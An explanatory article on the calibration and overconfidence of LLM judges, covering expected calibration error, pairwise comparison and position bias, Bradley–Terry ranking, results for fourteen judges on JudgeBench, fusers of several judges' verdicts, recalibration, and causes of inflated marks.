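# Overconfident LLM Judges and Pairwise Ranking of Candidate Answers

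## How language models grade answers, and what overconfidence means

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text by predicting one word or word-piece after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. An LLM judge is a language model that assesses answers, usually ones written by language models, by scoring or comparing them. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, filter the data that new models learn from, and choose which of several drafts a user will see. Human marking is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures are crude. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *From Generation to Judgment*, that those measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which works badly when a question allows many good answers.

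Grading is difficult when there is no answer key and a model must pick the best of several candidate answers to the same question or rank them. This happens whenever a developer uses best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and uses some method to choose which one to return. One simple method, self-consistency, chooses the final answer that occurs most often. If six of ten attempts at a sum give 42, the system returns 42. Self-consistency needs no judge, but it requires final answers that can match exactly, so it is of little use for essays or proofs. It also returns a wrong answer when most of the samples share the same mistake.

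### Scoring one answer, comparing two

A judge can look at the candidates one at a time. In pointwise scoring it gives each answer a mark without seeing the others. A minimal prompt would be:

> Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer: [text of one answer]. Rate this answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and clarity. Reply with the number only.

In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers and names the better one:

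> Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer A: [text]. Answer B: [text]. Which answer is more accurate and clear? Reply with A or B only.

Prompts used in practice are not much longer. They differ mainly in the scale and in whether the judge may declare a tie. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) gave their judges five verdicts to choose from, ranging from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". A judge can also read a whole list of candidates at once.

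### Calibration and its measure

A judge's verdict often comes with a degree of confidence. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the judge's accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a hundred predictions, each made with 80% confidence. If the confidence is calibrated, eighty of them should be correct. A judge is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. For example, if a judge gives ten verdicts with 90% confidence and six are correct, its accuracy is 60% and the gap is 30 percentage points.

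The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts judgments into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all judgments in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

If the same judge gives ten more verdicts at 60% confidence and five are correct, the second group has a gap of 10 points. Each group contains half the judgments, so the ECE is ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20 points. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so a judge with 60% confidence and 90% accuracy would also have a gap of 30 points. A large ECE is therefore evidence of overconfidence only if confidence is higher than accuracy.

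A judge can look better or worse calibrated depending on how its confidence is measured. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses three methods. The first is to ask the judge to state a confidence figure along with its verdict. The second is to ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and take the share of replies that agree with the majority. The third is to read the probabilities that the model assigns internally to the replies "A" and "B".

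A well-calibrated judge can still be bad at telling answers apart. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case. If a model is right 70% of the time, for example, and reports 70% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy does not guarantee good calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

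Conversely, a model's forecasts can be useless as probabilities but still of some use as an ordering, which matters more for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and forecast its chance of settling each one. Over 87 valid problems, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%), and the ECE was 51 points. A randomly chosen success still had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model settled four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. It was forecasting its own performance rather than judging answers, and with only nine successes, the 71% is a rough estimate.

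### Three different faults

Complaints about generous or overly certain judges tend to confuse three problems. Overrating is giving an answer a higher mark than it deserves, such as a 9 for work worth a 6. Overconfidence is being more certain of a mark than is justified, and a harsh judge can be just as overconfident as a generous one if it fails good answers and is sure it is right. Crowding is giving most answers the same mark. A judge that gave every answer a 5 might be right on average, but its marks couldn't be used to rank the answers.

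The literature does not always distinguish overconfidence from overrating answers or clustering scores in a narrow range. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that judges built on the Qwen models gave most mathematical solutions scores near 10 out of 10, while judges built on GPT-OSS spread their scores across the scale. The paper treats the clustering as a sign of overconfident scoring. But the scores don't include any statement of certainty, so the histogram shows only clustering, probably caused by overrating.

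The distinction matters for ranking because ranking needs only relative order. Suppose four answers deserve 4, 6, 7 and 8, and a judge adds two points to each, giving 6, 8, 9 and 10. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, states the general rule that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the winner unchanged, since higher scores stay higher and equal scores stay equal. So neither uniform overrating nor recalibrating the scores afterwards changes the ranking.

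If the judge adds four points instead of two, however, the marks should be 8, 10, 11 and 12, but a ten-point scale caps them at 8, 10, 10 and 10. Overrating has crowded the best three answers together at the top of the scale, so their order is lost. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge ties all of them. The system must then pick at random, which gives an expected quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for perfect selection.

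Ties like these are common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that answers people preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, and the ones they rejected scored only slightly lower. A finer scale reduces ties but still leaves many. Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 answers and found that a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, because the judges mostly wrote multiples of five. Two or more answers shared the top score on 77–78% of the questions when the judges gave accept-or-reject verdicts, and on 40–47% when they scored from 0 to 100.

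A judge assigns a probability to every possible mark before it writes one down, and these probabilities can help rank answers that receive the same mark. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking the single most likely mark with taking the probability-weighted average. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely marks tied in 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the averages picked the better answer 72% of the time.

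### What comparison can and cannot remove

Pairwise comparison avoids crowded scores because the judge compares two answers directly instead of placing each on a scale. Landesberg ran both methods with the same judge, GPT-5, on 7,000 pairs of answers. Scoring the answers separately produced ties in 59.8% of the pairs, while direct comparison produced ties in 3.9%. The judge captured 21.1% of the possible gain over random choice with separate scores and 61.2% with direct comparison, though 500 deliberately easy pairs somewhat inflate the latter figure. Comparison does not always do better. In small trials with two judges, it captured less of the possible gain than scoring did when each question had four candidate answers and every pair was judged.

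Comparing answers removes the need for a calibrated scale, but a judge can still be far too sure that A beats B. The judges that Tian and colleagues found overconfident were comparing pairs, not awarding marks. In a check on 490 pairs, Landesberg looked at the cases where GPT-5's internal probabilities favoured A most heavily. Those probabilities averaged 98%, but A was the better answer in only 61% of the cases. Asking the judge to state a probability reduced the average error from 27 points to 12. A comparison also produces a winner when both answers are wrong, and the verdict alone doesn't show this.

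### Position bias

Showing a judge two answers together can introduce position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Pointwise scoring cannot have this fault. To test for it, researchers swap the two answers and ask the judge again. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with 1,200 pairs for each of four judges, allowing no ties. The judges chose the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict on the answers, in 24% to 53% of pairs. Choosing at random would give 50%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and in 76.2% for the much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct.

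The direction of the bias varies from judge to judge. Gondara and colleagues scored each verdict from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring the first slot, and treated the score as the sum of a real preference q and a slot bias b. Swapping the answers flips the sign of q but doesn't change b, so the two verdicts are q + b and −q + b. Half their sum is the bias, and half their difference is the preference. DeepSeek and Qwen judges leaned slightly towards the second slot (b = −0.33), while a Nemotron judge leaned heavily towards the first (b = +0.89). The researchers also had judges compare an answer with an identical copy of itself, where a tie is the only sensible verdict. Qwen returned a tie 99.6% of the time and Nemotron 42.3%.

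The usual safeguard is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. Li and colleagues describe the common version, in which two conflicting verdicts count as a tie; Wang, Zhang and Choi average the two results instead. Either way, the number of calls to the judge doubles. Using only one order can skew the results. Gondara and colleagues judged every pair once, always with the earlier-listed answer in the first slot, and Nemotron's winner among four candidates was the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time. An unbiased judge would have chosen it about 25% of the time. Swapping the order corrects only for a bias towards one slot. It doesn't help when the judge has no preference between the answers, and if the verdict changes with the order on half the pairs, the tie rule turns those pairs into ties, which pairwise comparison was meant to avoid.

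### From verdicts to a ranking

A set of pairwise verdicts is not yet a ranking, particularly when some of them conflict. One common way to combine them is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength and derives its chance of winning from the difference in strengths. With strengths a and b, in the form that *DSArena* (2026) uses to rank data-science agents:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

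Two candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the stronger candidate's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable, usually with a small penalty that keeps an unbeaten candidate's strength from growing without limit. Only differences in strength affect the predictions, so, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to every strength changes none of them. The model also gives each candidate a single strength, so it cannot represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

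The win chances from this formula summarise the judge's verdicts, not the probability that an answer is correct. If the judge consistently favours long answers, long answers will get high strengths.

### Who does the ranking

A ranker is a model whose comparisons put candidate answers in order, and it is independent if it wrote none of them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gives direct evidence that authorship, or the appearance of it, affects confidence. The researchers gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The same wording appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Every model was more confident when the answer appeared as its own reply, and the average gap was 16 to 27 points, depending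 on how the researchers elicited confidence.

The experiment changed only the apparent author, so part of the effect should disappear when a prompt presents a model's own answer as someone else's, as ordinary comparison prompts do. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose this relabelling as an easy fix. A separate ranker goes further because it wrote none of the candidates. But if it learned from much the same data as the models that did, it can still favour the same wrong answer.

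## Fourteen judges tested for overconfidence

In August 2025, Tian and colleagues tested whether LLM judges' confidence matches their accuracy when they compare two answers. They ran 14 models on 350 pairs, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. Most of the judges were overconfident, many of them severely. All of them saw both answers, so comparison alone does not make a single verdict well calibrated.

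### The test pairs

The pairs come from *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark designed to be hard for judges. It draws on questions whose answers a program can check: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept only the questions on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and read alike, which makes it harder for a judge to rely on style.

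The design assumes that a model that cannot answer a question reliably will struggle to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer in 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs, but only 44.8% of pairs built the same way from its own answers. For GPT-4o, judging was about as hard as solving. It solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, though it was better at judging mathematics than at doing it (75% against 59%) and worse at judging code than at writing it (60% against 74%).

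Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models answering questions were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Because JudgeBench uses hard questions, the judges are probably more overconfident on it than they would be in everyday grading.

### Results for the fourteen judges

Tian and colleagues measured confidence in the three ways described earlier: the judge's stated confidence, agreement among ten repeated verdicts, and the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". They reported token probabilities for eight of the judges. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in points.

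| Judge | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.43 / 11.78 | 78.86 / 13.00 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.86 / 12.07 | 85.43 / 7.17 | 78.29 / 6.84 |
| o3-mini | 74.29 / 15.97 | 76.00 / 18.49 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.71 / 27.26 | 67.71 / 18.06 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.29 / 17.98 | 64.29 / 34.51 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.14 / 26.39 | 63.14 / 34.91 | 63.43 / 34.46 |
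| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.71 / 31.02 | 71.71 / 15.14 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.71 / 32.70 | 56.00 / 42.31 | 55.14 / 42.56 |
| GPT-4o | 49.71 / 39.25 | 49.71 / 47.09 | 50.86 / 45.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.71 / 36.21 | 50.57 / 47.89 | 48.29 / 50.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.00 / 47.37 | 42.86 / 54.31 | 43.43 / 53.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.43 / 30.49 | 52.57 / 14.43 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.86 / 57.03 | 28.29 / 67.43 | 28.00 / 66.05 |
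| Mistral-Nemo | 20.29 / 74.22 | 19.43 / 68.89 | 23.43 / 64.63 |

The more accurate judges mostly have lower ECE, but they aren't necessarily better at detecting their own errors. If a judge is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the ECE and accuracy in a cell gives the average confidence. For stated confidence, the sum is 89% for Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o and 95% for Mistral-Nemo. It is between 82% and 95% for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Flash (70%), while accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. By this estimate, nearly all the judges stated about the same confidence regardless of their accuracy, so the differences in ECE mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

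### Why some judges score far below 50%

A judge that guessed between two answers would be right about half the time. On 350 pairs, its accuracy would rarely fall outside 42% to 58%, so Mistral-Nemo's 20.29% needs another explanation. The most likely explanation is how the benchmark treats verdicts that change with the order of the answers.

Tan and colleagues showed each pair to the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and counted the pair as correct only if the two verdicts together favoured the right answer, so a judge that contradicted itself got no credit. A judge that tosses a coin each time is right in both orders on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. Mistral-7B, an older relative of Mistral-Nemo, picked the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.43%. JudgeLM-7B, which was trained specifically for judging, scored 25.14% and was inconsistent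 on 59.71% of pairs, so it consistently preferred the wrong answer on at most about 15%. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to prompt wording, also shows both orders but marks each verdict separately, so a judge that always answers "A" gets 50%.

Tian and colleagues do not say how they scored reversed verdicts, but they probably followed the original rule. They report 50.86% accuracy for GPT-4o with token probabilities, the same figure that Tan and colleagues reported for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Badly formatted replies may also have lowered some scores, since the prompts required a strict format.

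If they did follow that rule, the ECE figures overstate the overconfidence in a single verdict. The judge reports its confidence in one verdict, but a pair counts as accurate only if both verdicts are right. A judge that is right 70% of the time in either order and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if its errors in the two orders are independent, it is right both times on only 49% of pairs, and its ECE is 21 points.

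How much this matters depends on how many of a judge's failures were reversals. A reversed pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so if every failure were a reversal, half of the verdicts on the failed pairs would be right. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy per verdict would then be 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or about 60%. That is still about 34 points below its average confidence, so Mistral-Nemo is badly overconfident even in that case. GPT-4o's accuracy would rise to about 75%, leaving a gap of 14 points. Qwen3-235B's accuracy would rise to 88.7%, almost matching its average confidence of about 89.2%. It is unlikely that all of any judge's failures were reversals, but the evidence of overconfidence is much stronger for the weak judges than for the strongest ones.

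### The three readings disagree

A judge's calibration error (ECE) can nearly double depending on how its confidence is measured. Claude Sonnet 4 was 64.29% accurate both when it stated its confidence and when it gave ten verdicts, but its ECE was 18 points with stated confidence and 34.5 with ten verdicts. The ten verdicts must have been almost unanimous, since accuracy and the higher ECE add up to nearly 99%. ECE was higher with ten verdicts than with stated confidence for nine of the 14 judges.

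Agreement among repeated verdicts measures how stable a judge is, but a stable judge can still be wrong. Other researchers have found similar stability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict ten times out of ten on 92.5% of items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76% to 82%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports less stability in two smaller judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average. The flips were concentrated in a minority of the 29 tasks. Roughly a third of the tasks had none, while the verdicts on others were close to a coin toss.

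Sampling worked much better for some judges that reason at length before answering. With the majority vote, DeepSeek-R1 gained nearly nine points of accuracy and its ECE fell from 12 to 7, while R1-Distill-Llama gained 12 points and halved its ECE. Perhaps their reasoning varies between samples, which makes agreement stronger evidence. But Qwen3-235B and o3-mini also reason, and their calibration got slightly worse. For open-ended questions, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) found that agreement across samples was the most reliable measure it tried. But a judge choosing between A and B can give only one wrong answer, so its errors agree more easily across samples.

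Token probabilities did worse than stated confidence for six of the eight judges that had both. This fits the GPT-5 check described earlier, in which Landesberg found stated probabilities closer to the truth. According to Landesberg, this is because token probabilities show how sure the model is after it has committed to a form of answer. But the stated probabilities were still imprecise. When GPT-5 gave the first answer a 60% to 80% chance of being better, it was better only 46% of the time.

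A measure of confidence can also have a lower ECE yet fail to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three sets of pairs that people had already judged. Stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three, at 13 to 15 points against 21 to 24 for token probabilities. But a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 48% to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. With token probabilities the figure was 66% to 73%. Token probabilities would therefore work better for discarding this judge's doubtful verdicts, despite their higher ECE.

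### The TH-Score

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE gives too little weight to the verdicts that matter most in practice, the ones confident enough to accept automatically or doubtful enough to throw away. Their alternative, the TH-Score, looks only at verdicts with confidence within a margin ε of 100% or of 0%. The usual margin is 10 points, so it covers verdicts above 90% or below 10%:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × coverage

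Accuracy is the percentage of verdicts within those bands that are correct, and coverage is the percentage of all verdicts that fall in them. The score is zero when half of the covered verdicts are correct and negative when fewer are. GPT-4.1 placed 38% of its verdicts in the bands and got 83.46% of those right, so its score should be (e^0.3346 − 1) × 38, or about 15.1, but the paper's tables list 7.55. The values in the tables are generally about half of what the formula gives, which does not affect a ranking.

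Another error in the tables does affect the ranking. Qwen3-235B has a TH-Score of 17.52 and DeepSeek-R1 has 14.59 in the main results, but these values are swapped in the table that varies the margin. The reported scores therefore don't show which of the two is better. The values for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are also swapped.

Even with correct tables, the TH-Score would be a poor measure of calibration. It pools the two bands, so a correct verdict held at 5% confidence raises the score as much as one held at 95%. It also rewards a judge for making many confident claims. With token probabilities, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 (78% against 63%) and far better calibrated (an ECE of 7 against 34), yet its TH-Score was lower (2.96 against 7.36). The score also depends on the margin chosen. GPT-4o had no verdicts in the bands with a margin of 5 points, 21% with 10 and 72% with 15. Its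 accuracy in the bands was 71% with a margin of 10 points and 54% with 15.

The bands show how far a user could trust a confident verdict. Llama-3.3-70B was right on 54% of the verdicts it placed in them. Mistral-Nemo placed 89% of its verdicts there and was right on 20% of those.

### A judge that reads other judges

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose a model they call a fuser. Several judges first compare the two answers, each giving a choice, a confidence figure and an explanation. The fuser then reads the question, both answers and the judges' reports, and gives its own verdict and confidence. It is instructed to give more weight to the quality of an explanation than to the judge's stated confidence.

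The best fuser was Qwen3-235B, with 86.29% accuracy and an ECE of 6.42, compared with 77.43% and 11.78 when it judged alone. Part of that gain comes from consulting several judges. A majority vote without a fuser reached 80% accuracy and an ECE of 10.77. The best weighted vote, which gives more weight to judges whose confidence is less uncertain, reached 81.71% and 8.48. Reading the explanations therefore added 4.6 points of accuracy over the best weighted vote and 6.3 over the majority vote for the strongest fuser.

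Of the 12 models that Tian and colleagues tried as fusers, only Qwen3-235B, o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were more accurate than the best vote, and seven were less accurate than a plain majority vote. Mistral-Nemo improved the most over its solo result, by 47 points, but only to 67.43%, so counting the votes without it would have been more accurate.

Two fusers got worse in at least one respect. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 76.86% to 68.57%, and its ECE rose from 12 to 21. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 49.71%, but its ECE rose from 39 to 44. GPT-4o overruled the majority 118 times and was right in six of those cases, while Qwen3-235B did so 46 times and was right in 34. GPT-4o had also written all the answers, and the benchmark contains only questions on which it had been inconsistent, which made it a poor choice for a fuser. DeepSeek-R1 didn't have this disadvantage and was one of the two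 best judges when working alone, so skill at comparing answers evidently doesn't guarantee skill at weighing other judges' arguments.

### Newer models

The judges in this test date from 2025 or earlier. ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, tests later models on a different task. The models answer questions themselves and state the probability that they are right. The 200 private multiple-choice questions are divided equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

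The best models did well. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 76% and an ECE of 6.9 points, GPT-5 at its standard setting had 77% and 6.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 83% and 8.6. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had 70.5% and 5.3. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

Two of Tian's judges also appear in ConfidenceBench, and both rank near the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 16.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 18.8. Later versions of Claude Sonnet improved, to 11.0 for version 4.5 and 9.6 for 4.6. Newer models aren't always better calibrated, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, had the worst ECE of the 15, at 34.4. These results make it plausible that the best newer models would also be less overconfident as judges, but answering a multiple-choice question differs enough from comparing two long answers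 that only a test on pairs would settle it.

### Correcting a judge's confidence afterwards

Users can correct a judge's confidence figures without changing the judge. Badshah and colleagues address the position bias that distorts the JudgeBench scores by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the probabilities given to the same answer. A judge that gives 95% to whichever answer comes first ends up at 50%, which correctly reflects that it has no preference. In most of their tests, this method gave a lower ECE than token probabilities or stated confidence from a single order.

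They then use a set of labelled pairs to set a certainty threshold, and verdicts below it are not used. To keep errors among accepted verdicts to 10%, the threshold must let through at least nine correct labelled verdicts for every wrong one, plus ten more correct ones as a margin for the unseen case. In tests with the 10% limit, 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. The limit is guaranteed only on average, and only if the new pairs are of the same kind as the labelled ones.

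Recalibration rescales the confidence figures, usually by adjusting their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a confidence p. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75% and 50% stays at 50%, so the same answer still wins a comparison. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, which makes it more flexible but adds a second constant that could be fitted badly.

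*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Thirteen judges stated the probability that a single answer was correct, in eight domains including arithmetic, reading comprehension, summarisation and code. The researchers fitted each correction in one domain and applied it in another, making 1,176 such transfers. They counted a transfer as harmful if it increased the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

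In the main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling did harm 34% of the time and temperature scaling 13%. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled examples from the new task reduced temperature scaling's rate to 9%. It also produced the lowest ECE of any method tested, but that was still 25 points, compared with 39 for the uncorrected scores. Most of the judges were small models and each domain had only 40 answers, so the individual figures are rough.

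Afrin and Shihab show that checking whether the judge's answers are correct about as often in both domains isn't enough to establish that its confidence scores are accurate in both. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the other half 25%, and these scores are accurate in the first domain. In a second domain, the answers rated 75% could be right only a quarter of the time and those rated 25% three-quarters of the time. Half of the answers would still be correct and the judge's scores would look the same, but every score would be off by 50 percentage points, an error that only labels from the second domain would reveal.

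A correction fitted on another domain may harm stronger judges more, because their uncorrected scores are already better. Among four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores worse on average, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 examples from the new task improved them and never did harm. Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions. When the researchers accepted only answers rated at 50% or more, Platt scaling fitted on other domains pushed so many scores below that threshold that the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and abstentions rose by more than 40%.

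## Why judges rate answers too highly

Tian and colleagues measured judges' overconfidence but left its root causes to future work. Researchers have since tested several explanations for why judges are overconfident and why they mark too generously. The most detailed measurements of generous marking come from search, where a judge grades how well a passage answers a query. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models grade passages singly and in pairs, and compared the results with human labels.

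### Overrating in search results

The passages came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a series of search evaluations in which trained assessors grade passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The overrate ratio is the share of passages that the judge grades higher than the assessors did. The mean bias is the average of the judge's grade minus the assessors' grade. If the assessors give three passages 0, 1 and 3 and the judge gives them 1, 1 and 2, the overrate ratio is one third, but the mean bias is zero because the errors cancel.

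For the pairwise test, the researchers paired passages of different quality for the same query and showed each pair in both orders, with no option to declare a tie. A judge could choose the better passage both times, choose the worse one both times, or switch when the order changed. Each cell below gives the 2019 figure, then the 2020 figure.

| Judge | Marked too high (%) | Marked too low (%) | Mean bias | Better passage both times (%) | Verdict reversed (%) | Worse passage both times (%) |
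|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.8 / 66.5 | 8.4 / 5.4 | 0.736 / 0.895 | 50.4 / 53.8 | 43.7 / 39.9 | 5.9 / 6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7 / 51.1 | 12.2 / 8.0 | 0.564 / 0.691 | 57.6 / 60.0 | 32.0 / 29.8 | 10.4 / 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2 / 55.1 | 10.5 / 7.5 | 0.557 / 0.646 | 56.5 / 61.4 | 35.6 / 30.4 | 7.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47.0 / 44.6 | 10.3 / 6.6 | 0.459 / 0.516 | 50.6 / 54.4 | 45.4 / 41.5 | 4.0 / 4.0 |

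(For Llama in 2020 the paper prints 23.8% reversed, but the other two outcomes leave 29.8%.)

All four judges marked passages too high at least four times as often as too low. This is partly because a judge can only err upwards on a passage that deserves a 0, so even random errors inflate the marks of irrelevant passages. Most errors were small, and irrelevant passages often got a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3. When the judges could answer only "relevant" or "not relevant", they overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%.

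The probability that a judge assigned to its chosen mark was almost the same whether the judge was right or wrong. On the 2019 data, Gemma's probability averaged 98.7% when it correctly called a passage relevant and 98.9% when it wrongly did so.

In the pairwise test, when a judge chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. But the judges changed their choice when the order was swapped on 30% to 45% of pairs, including nearly a third of those that paired a top passage with an irrelevant one. On about three-quarters of the pairs where they changed their choice, they gave it a probability above 95% in both orders. Swapping the order therefore revealed far more doubtful verdicts than checking the probabilities did.

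Yu and colleagues count reversals as overrating, arguing that the judge treats the worse passage as equal to the better one. This argument is weak because a reversal shows that position outweighed content, and the judge may just as well be underrating the better passage.

These judges have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, but larger models can overrate answers too. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. It gave them an average of 1.44 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24. The averages for groundedness (whether an answer follows from the documents the chatbot retrieved) were nearly the same, at 1.67 from GPT-5.4 and 1.63 from the human raters.

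### No reference answer

A judge without an answer key has to work out what a correct answer would be. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges without an answer key gave wrong answers too much credit. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge was strict on legal questions that came with official answers, accepting about 3% of the answers that people had marked wrong and rejecting 15% of those they had marked right.

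The contrast fits the explanation, but the tasks, judges and prompts all differ. GPT-5.4's marks also fit it, because the judge had the retrieved documents, which are enough to check whether an answer is grounded but not always whether it is correct. A clean test would have one judge grade the same answers with and without a reference. References also introduce errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that judges relying only on references give low marks to correct answers that the references omit.

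### Fluent text and other surface cues

Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, and a judge may take the fluency as a sign of quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives an example from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 wrote a ruling with deeply flawed legal analysis that scored only 37 out of 100, the highest of the models tested. The human judges remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another model, used as an automatic grader, gave marks that differed substantially from theirs. But the study did not vary fluency while keeping the legal content fixed, so it can't show that fluency misled the automatic grader.

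Yu and colleagues varied the surface of the text by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the judge had marked irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version added a true answer that avoided the query's words, another added an uninformative sentence containing "goldfish" and "grow", and a third repeated the query. Repeating the query was enough for Gemma to give most of the passages the top mark, though Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. The true answers mostly earned a 1 or a 2. Because only one sentence changed, the experiment isolates its cue well, but it tests word overlap rather than fluency.

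They also rewrote passages while trying to preserve the meaning. Every judge gave the summaries lower marks, and switching between active and passive voice made no difference. Lengthening passages raised the marks of poorly rated ones and lowered some high marks, but random changes would have the same effect.

A judge can also find an error and approve the answer anyway. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that search for evidence before deciding, and gave them a cue that pointed towards a particular verdict. When the cue misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, the judge had usually written the right conclusion and then overridden it to agree with the cue. Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B more often stopped searching early or invented a reason. Other language models classified these failures, so the proportions are uncertain. Emphatic claims of correctness in an answer might act as the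 same kind of cue, but the experiment did not test that.

### Preference for a model's own wording

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own answer may be right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code. Looking only at criteria that an answer had failed, they divided how often each of 12 judges wrongly passed its own answers by how often it wrongly passed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

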